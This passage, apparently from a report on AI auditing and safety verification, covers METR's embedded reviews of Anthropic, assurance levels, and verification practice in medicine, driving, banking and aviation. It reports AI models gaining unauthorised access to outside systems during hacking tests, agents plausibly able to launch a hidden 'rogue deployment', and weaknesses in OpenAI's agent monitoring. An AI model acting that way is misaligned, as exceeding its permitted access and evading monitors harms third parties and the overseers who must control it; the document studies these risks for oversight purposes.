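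The simplest arrangement is for the company to remove the most sensitive passages from a document before sending it to the auditor. This is safe, but the auditor can't judge the importance of passages they haven't seen. Alternatively, the auditor can read the full document on the company's premises and leave with only notes that the company has checked. For the most sensitive records, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving access to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to rely on those members' judgement.

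Embedded access goes further. Under the terms announced in October, Сизов writes, six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models during the eleven-week assessment.

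Auditors who work inside a company can discover records they would not have known to request. For example, they may learn from talking with engineers that there was a second set of test results, besides the set an outsider would receive on request.

Preparing for an outside review can turn up problems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later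 search of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

Access also lets an auditor compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a less certain estimate. The central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it suggested a comfortable margin that the private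 figures did not support.

### How to report what readers can't see

If a company removes evidence from an audit report, the auditor can at least describe what is missing. METR now opens its reports with a redaction summary, where it discloses whether the company used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Its November 2026 assessment also has a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how much the training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

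A summary like this can't replace the evidence, but it shows readers how much they have to trust the auditor, which in this case was a lot. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of redacted data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

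One remedy for redaction is to let a second independent reader see the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but wants the US Congress to obtain the full text, by subpoena if necessary. A regulator or legislature could then confirm that the public conclusions follow from the private evidence without releasing that evidence to competitors.

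### Four levels of assurance

Two independent audits can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues intend their four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference.

| Level | What it adds | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check of particular systems that relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
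| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions still, with continuous access to the full range of relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would materially change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

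The highest levels of assurance face both technical and organisational obstacles. To rule out deception, the auditor has to know that the company has shown them everything relevant. Inspecting ten models thoroughly isn't enough if there might be an eleventh. The auditor would need an account of all the company's computing hardware and what ran on it, and a way to check that account independently. Cryptographic proofs of training and inference could provide part of this evidence, but they are still too slow or too limited to cover a whole frontier company. The auditor would also need permanent, secure access to records that companies now share for a few weeks, if at all. Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and philanthropists to pay for research and early trials, so that the higher levels are ready when they are needed.

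METR's eleven-week assessment only partly matches the second level of the scale. METR had similar access to internal data, private documents and staff, but it examined one question instead of the company's risks as a whole, and Anthropic removed the computing check that would have made the assessment more complete.

People from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems or sell related services helped write the scale, and these organisations would gain from greater demand for audits. Their interest is a reason to look for independent evidence that level 2 audits prevent harm. No such evidence exists yet. Their interest has little bearing on whether the levels describe real differences in evidence, since any reader can check that an auditor who reproduces a result knows more than one who copies it.

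### What METR found in 2026

| Work | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Internal models, their written reasoning, and company information | AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but not make them highly robust |
| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research, May | The company's report and additional non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not on the evidence in the report |
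| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, October | The internal risk report alone | Agreed that the risk was low, with little confidence in the company's methods |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data, private documents and about 15 interviews | Progress about twice as fast as before |

The pilot examined how the four companies used AI agents internally, including unreleased models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

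METR tested the companies' models itself and read the models' raw reasoning. It also used information from the companies, public documents and an exercise at Anthropic in which an embedded tester attacked the company's defences. It concluded that agents in that period plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to protect one well against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected agents to get substantially better at this within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

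METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later tested the defences more directly. They spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitored its internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use, and that METR has not verified the repairs.

In its reviews of Anthropic's reports, METR has repeatedly accepted the company's conclusion but not its argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown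 that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

The sample size matters. If, for example, 15 researchers were asked whether a model could do their job and all of them said no, the true share of researchers who would say yes could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. Badly worded questions would add to that uncertainty. METR also found a gap in the report's logic, which did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it could do all of it.

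METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since shown that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. An auditor who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have had nothing to report. But the method also matters, because a company that reaches a correct conclusion by a poor method may use the same method on the next model, when the risk may no longer be low.

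Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published one review of the original and another that anticipated the revisions, and recommends that readers use the first. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had also reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model and listed the differences between its reviews. Publishing separate reviews is useful because a company could otherwise correct its report quietly and leave readers with a review of faults that no longer appear in it.

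In October, Jurkovic and colleagues examined a longer argument in which Anthropic defended eight claims about misalignment, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known problems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

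### The speed of research at Anthropic

The November assessment is the most detailed and the hardest to check. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a person-year. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes measures from several stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model.

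The main finding is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

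That interval allows for chance within a single method of analysis. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. It was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Readers can't choose between these explanations from the published figures alone. Many of Anthropic's benchmark scores are also close to the maximum, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

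Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that pattern no longer fits when the internal models are included. An auditor who tested only released models might have reported that little had changed.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by the time of the assessment, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks, so this is one of the conclusions that outsiders are least able to verify.

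On the same day, METR published a second review of what Anthropic had told the public in August. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a separate post that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that it looked to her as if the threshold had been crossed, based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy. By publishing the milder joint verdict and tolerating a stronger personal one, METR helps readers see how far informed people disagree about the same evidence.

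The November result also affects how long the earlier conclusions will hold. In its pilot and its October review, METR relied heavily on what the models could not yet do. If the models are now improving twice as fast, conclusions based on those limits may hold for only half as long.

### Whether voluntary access is enough

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company admit a team of embedded outside evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Gyges, writing before the company announced detailed terms, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people, only some of whom evaluate models, can monitor a company with thousands of employees.

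METR has acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that these relationships shaped the design of its pilot. In the November assessment, it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access. As one reader commented beneath the *Frontier Risk Report*, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Anthropic has replied to the general worry, though not to Gyges by name. It says that it wants to be publicly accountable for decisions whose details it can't publish, and that deep access narrows the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know. Giving up its veto over reports addresses part of the criticism but not the point about authority, because the company can still decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report.

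In 2026, METR publicly rejected the reasoning in several of Anthropic's safety arguments and gave a figure for an acceleration that the company had described more vaguely. An assessor with no legal power can publish such findings, and the company then has to answer for them, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But such an assessor can't compel the company to produce a missing record or restore a check it has cancelled, and it can't promise the public another report next year.

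### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and agreed to engage external auditors by 31 December. Anthropic, one of the signatories, describes the pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Even an excellent evaluation may not check whether the company follows its own safety policy. A signatory could therefore keep the pledge with a narrow test, so the scope of each engagement matters as well as its existence.

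Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. These developers can't withdraw quietly after an unfavourable draft report, as the companies in METR's pilot could have done, and auditors don't have to rely on a company's goodwill to return. The delay gives companies time to prepare their records and auditors time to recruit, but at least one more year of very fast progress will pass before the first compulsory audit.

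A legal duty to be audited does not guarantee a good audit, because the company may still choose and pay the auditor, and the auditor can learn little without the right to see records and question staff. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. The platform audits showed that auditors also need criteria for judging what they see.

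### Who audits the auditors

Accreditation is one way for customers and regulators to tell a competent auditor from a firm that merely sells certificates. An accreditation body, usually one per country, checks that the firms issuing certificates are competent and impartial. For AI, the relevant standard is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It covers audits of how an organisation manages AI, so accreditation under it doesn't show that a firm can test a frontier model for hidden objectives or dangerous abilities.

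Brundage and colleagues want a separate programme for frontier auditors, with different grades and endorsements for particular specialities. They would let auditors subcontract or form consortia, because few organisations have experts in all of model evaluation, computer security and corporate governance. They also propose legal protection for auditors and researchers who work in good faith, provided the auditors follow established good practice.

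They would place the auditors under a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would give auditors a reason not to be too lenient, which clients who want a favourable report will never give them. Growing the profession fast enough would be difficult. If the body sets a high standard at once, there may be too few qualified auditors for all the companies that need one. If it sets a low standard, the first compulsory audits may turn into the box-ticking that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

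## Why critical fields demand stricter verification

Regulators in medicine, transport and finance tend to want more evidence before an AI system goes into use, and in some fields they want someone other than the developer to examine it. This is because errors can do irreversible harm to people who did not choose the software. A hospital can't undo a fatal dose that its software recommended, whereas a retailer can repay its customers if a chatbot misstates the refund terms.

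### Severe harm, many people and no way to opt out

Most software companies learn from the mistakes their customers report. This is a poor way to find faults that kill or permanently injure people, because the correction comes too late for those already harmed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices, in 182 recall events, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events and affected about 935,000 units.

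How strict a check should be depends on both how severe the harm would be and whether someone could step in before it occurs. A radiologist has time to overrule a mark on an X-ray, whereas a pilot may have only seconds to judge a collision warning. But even people with enough time may miss errors, as the doctors who used the biased cost algorithm mostly did.

The number of people exposed matters because a model repeats its mistakes wherever it runs. A doctor's bad habit harms that doctor's patients, but the Epic sepsis alarm scored patients in hundreds of hospitals. Suppose a fault harms 1 patient in 10,000. A clinic with 2,000 patients a year has an 18% chance of seeing at least one case in a year, while a system that handles 20 million patients would harm about 2,000 of them. But anyone who pooled the records of those 20 million would notice the fault quickly. Wide exposure is therefore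 as much a reason to release systems gradually and share incident reports as to test them longer beforehand.

Some people exposed to an AI system's mistakes can't opt out. A customer who distrusts a chatbot can telephone instead, but a pedestrian can't decide which cars use the street, and a borrower may find that every lender relies on similar scores. Developers lose no business when such people are unhappy, so somebody else has to check the systems on their behalf. This lack of choice is a better argument for an independent checker and published results than for any particular level of safety. It doesn't prove that an AI system must be safer than whatever it replaces, because pedestrians also never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers.

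### The rule of three

Critical fields need stricter methods mainly because the acceptable failure rate is often so low that ordinary testing cannot show whether a system meets it.

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

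(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total.

The same rule works for hours of operation. A common target for the most dangerous failures in aviation is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion hours. Demonstrating this would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

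Real tests often don't meet the rule's assumptions. For example, 3,000 drives along one dry road are not 3,000 independent trials of driving. The count also restarts when the system changes, unless the developer can show that the old results still apply. Simulation provides more trials for less money, but the auditor has to check that the simulator reproduces the situations in which the real system would fail.

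### What 271 million driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the US rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that test drives alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

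Waymo, a commercial driverless taxi service, now reports almost that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five US urban areas through June 2026. It compares its crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

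| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| A serious injury or a death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |

This is strong evidence that the cars have been involved in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on those streets. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Even with a count of only three serious crashes, the long-run average is plausibly at most about nine, which would still be 85% below the human figure.

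Errors in the comparison are a more serious concern than chance. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises its figure for human drivers' injury crashes using a national estimate that 32% of such crashes go unreported. That estimate may not fit these cities, but without it Waymo's injury crashes would still be about 74% lower than human drivers'. Waymo doesn't make this correction when comparing serious injuries. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it published the underlying methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets others download the data.

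The result also supports a narrower claim than "safer than a human". The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says there isn't enough data on how far different kinds of people drive to compare its cars with sober, attentive ones. The figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. They also combine many versions of the software, so they are weaker evidence about the latest one. The improvement varied by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% lower than expected, while rear-end crashes were only 48% lower and made up almost half of Waymo's total.

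Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a separate, statistically significant conclusion about deaths, and it doesn't publish one. Even if nobody had died, the rule of three would put the upper bound at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the national average that Kalra and Paddock used. With one death, the bound would rise to about 1.75. A fleet five times as safe as that average would still have a 45% chance of at least one death over this distance, so a single death would reveal little about whether the fleet is safer than average. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but measuring its size would take many more miles.

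### The cost of waiting

Strict checks can lead to deaths, because people go without a useful system while the checks continue. Waymo cites a model from the research institute RAND in which releasing cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting several years for much safer ones. Waymo benefits from this argument, but the reasoning is sound if the cars are safer at the start, which a check has to establish first.

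A simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that a one-year check delays a hospital system that would prevent 100 deaths in that year if it works, but cause 300 if it is faulty. (The figures are invented.) If p is the probability that it is faulty, waiting saves lives when

300p > 100(1 − p),

or when p is above 25%. A regulator can also change the numbers. A limited release reduces the deaths that a faulty system can cause, and a faster check reduces the deaths from delay.

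Medicine offers some evidence both for and against waiting for stricter verification. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI support helped radiologists detect more cancers, so a clinic that waited for the full results probably missed some in the meantime. But devices that reach the market with little evidence seem to have more problems later. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

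*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, most of which were probably also in the earlier study. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank once the researchers allowed for other differences between the devices. They estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Part of the original gap may reflect the kind of product, because software combined with hardware had more than four times the recall hazard of software alone. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault, so an unmonitored device may look safer than it is. The two studies make it plausible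 that clinical evidence prevents failures, but they don't prove it.

Manufacturers have tried to get some of these checks removed. In October 2025 the company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt certain radiology software from review before sale. It argued that the burden leads manufacturers to offer a narrower range of uses in the United States, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. The FDA refused in April 2026 for reasons that included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency also denied that one clearance proves a manufacturer's competence. The company's account of how firms behave is credible, but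 it doesn't measure how many patients would have benefited from the missing products.

### Who checks, and when they check again

Critical fields have settled on quite different arrangements.

| Field | Who checks | Main evidence | What triggers a new check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act, such as hiring | Usually the developer itself | Technical documentation and a quality management system | A substantial modification |
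| Medical devices in the US | The FDA | Usually, similarity to a device already on sale | A significant change outside an agreed plan |
| Medical devices in the EU | Usually a notified body | Clinical evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system | A significant change to the device |
| Models in US banks | Experts who are independent enough to challenge the developers | Review of the design, comparison with real outcomes, and monitoring | Poor performance, a changed model or a new use |
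| Aircraft | An aviation authority | Analysis of possible failures, tests, and records that trace each requirement | A design change that could affect safety |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that they meet the law, before anyone sells or uses them. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. AI is also high-risk if it is part of the safety equipment of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product.

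Developers assess their own systems, with no outside examiner, for every use on the high-risk list except biometrics, such as face recognition, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online guide to that part of the Act. A developer of a biometric system may also do its own assessment if it has fully applied the official standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU state to carry out these assessments. The European Commission's *Annex 7* adds that a notified body must refuse a certificate, with detailed reasons, if the system fails the requirements. If the fault is in the training data, the developer has to retrain the system before applying again.

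Software that helps control a city's water supply can therefore be self-assessed, while some face recognition systems need outside assessment. The difference is hard to justify by the severity of the harm. The Commission may extend outside assessment to other uses, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. A shortage of assessors could thus keep the rules looser than the risk seems to warrant.

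These rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sold a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 would never have to assess it unless it significantly changed the design, so it would have a reason to put off improvements.

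Once the rules apply, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Changes to a system that continues to learn in use are exempt if the developer specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

### Medical devices

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most went through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Novel devices can go through the De Novo route, in which the manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that under 510(k), gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next, because the older product may never have had rigorous clinical tests either.

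Government review can involve less clinical evidence than patients might expect. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that, at the time of approval, manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for half of the devices. For another quarter, they stated that they had done none. Most of the studies used existing records, and only 2% involved randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave results by sex.

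AI systems can change after approval, so the FDA lets manufacturers have planned changes reviewed in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and what effects they may have. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For instance, a plan might let a company retrain its software on images from a new scanner if the software still finds 90% of tumours in a fixed set of test cases. The original review covers later changes only if the manufacturer foresaw them.

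In the EU, notified bodies already assess most medical software under the law on medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting such devices from most of the AI Act, but Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026. From August 2028 the assessment will therefore also cover the AI Act's requirements. *New EU rules* (2026), by the manufacturers' association MedTech Europe, welcomes new uniform procedures for notified bodies and describes the present system as long criticised for being unpredictable and inconsistent.

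### Banks

From 2011, US banks checked their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", critical review by experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get a model changed.

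These experts normally validate a model before the bank first uses it. They examine whether its design and assumptions make sense, then compare its outputs with what happened. For a credit model, they might check whether borrowers with a predicted default rate of 2% defaulted about that often. If the bank has an urgent need, it may use the model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring or limits on its use. The bank should review the model again when performance departs from expectations or when staff want to use it for something new. The same principles apply to models from outside vendors, even though the vendor may refuse to share its code or data.

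The new guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences, so a bank could follow it closely and still need a separate check of whether the model treats applicants fairly.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. A bank therefore has detailed guidance for a conventional credit score, but only a general expectation of suitable controls for an agent that approves payments. Medicine has a similar gap, as the FDA has been asking the public how it should regulate devices based on generative AI. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems in general get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts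 or food supplies. If the reasons for strict checks are sound, they also apply to a general-purpose model when a hospital or bank relies on it for a critical decision.

### Aviation

Aviation authorities certify the design of an aircraft before airlines may use it, and they must approve later changes that could affect its safety. Engineers combine tests with an analysis of how each part could fail, and keep records that link every safety requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Authorities don't expect anyone to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone, and *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows why this would be impractical for software.

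They also add backups. Suppose two units do the same job, and an accident requires both to fail in the same hour. If their failures are independent, each unit needs a failure rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, because multiplying the two rates gives roughly 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, about 95,000 failure-free hours would establish that rate for each unit, whereas testing the pair as a whole would take 3 billion hours.

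Redundant systems may not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), 27 programmers wrote separate versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two copies of one neural network would fail on the same inputs, and two networks trained on the same data may share many faults. Engineers also can't trace a safety requirement to particular weights in a network the way they can trace one to lines of code. One solution is to have a simpler conventional program monitor the network and overrule it.

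The AI Act affects EU aviation only indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules for safety equipment that uses AI, it must take the Act's requirements into account, but the existing authorities and certification procedures stay in place.

### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification avoids the rule of three by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range, rather than testing a sample of inputs.

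The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its original version looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

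*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for proving properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit calculates a number x. If x is positive, the unit is on and outputs x; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to solve.

Suppose a network has one unit, which takes an input x from 0 to 3 and outputs max(0, x − 1). We can prove that the output never exceeds 2 by considering the unit's two states. If the unit is off, the output is 0. If it is on, the output is x − 1, which is at most 2 because x is at most 3. The proof covers every input in the range, including those that testers would not try.

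With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. The program instead searches for an input that would break the property, and considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to. Finding such an input gives engineers an exact example of the fault, and showing that none exists proves the property.

Katz and colleagues checked 42 networks for one property and proved that none would give "clear of conflict" as its best advice when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found inputs that violated some other properties, and in some cases the program ran out of time.

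Researchers have since extended such proofs to much larger networks. They can prove properties of image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually by calculating limits on what each layer can output. In 2022 the annual competition for these tools included a classifier with 138 million parameters, although the easiest questions about it allowed only a single pixel to change. The usual property is local robustness. If f(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, the tool tries to prove that

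f(x′) = f(x) whenever no pixel of x′ differs from x by more than ε.

Such a proof covers one image and its near neighbours. It doesn't show that the original label was correct, or that the classifier will recognise the same object from another angle. For small control networks with few inputs, like those of ACAS Xu, engineers can sometimes prove a property across the system's whole operating range.

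A faster computer isn't enough to prove that a model is safe, because a proof requires a precise statement about inputs and outputs. The position and speed of an approaching aircraft are numbers, so engineers can write down which advice would be wrong. No comparable formula defines harmful medical advice or all the conversations in which a patient might receive it. A developer could prove that a model never produces certain words, but the model could still give the same advice in other words.

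A proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the network. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, ACAS Xu may give advice that is correct for that distance but still causes a collision. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that broke properties a verifier had supposedly proved. An auditor who receives a proof should therefore check the exact property, the range of inputs, the version of the network and the arithmetic it uses.

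It is often more useful to verify the ordinary software around a model, such as the order-lookup program behind the retailer's chatbot.

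## What happens after an audit: publication, correction and enforcement

Few AI auditors can halt the use of a system until a fault is fixed, as an aviation authority can by grounding an aircraft. What happens after they report depends on who else receives the report, whether anyone must respond to it, who checks the fixes, and the consequences of doing nothing. Three well-documented cases differ on all of these points.

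| | Gender Shades, a 2018 study of face-analysis products | New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring tools | The EU's Digital Services Act, on large online platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the findings | The companies, then the public | The employer, which must post a summary | The platform and its regulators, then the public |
| Who must answer | Nobody | Nobody | The platform, unless the audit was fully positive |
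| Who checks the repair | The researchers, who repeated their test | Nobody, though the next yearly audit may show a change | The next yearly auditor, and the European Commission if it investigates |
| Cost of leaving a fault in place | Bad publicity | None under this law | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, if the Commission finds a breach |

### Naming companies in public

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had no legal power over the companies they audited in Gender Shades. In May 2017 they tested products from Microsoft and IBM, along with Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. All three products guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. The test photographs showed members of parliament and were more balanced by sex and skin type than earlier collections.

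In December 2017, the companies audited in "Gender Shades" received a version of the paper that named none of them. The results were published with the companies' names in February 2018. Security researchers handle software flaws in much the same way, giving a private warning before they publish.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces each product got wrong.

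| | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
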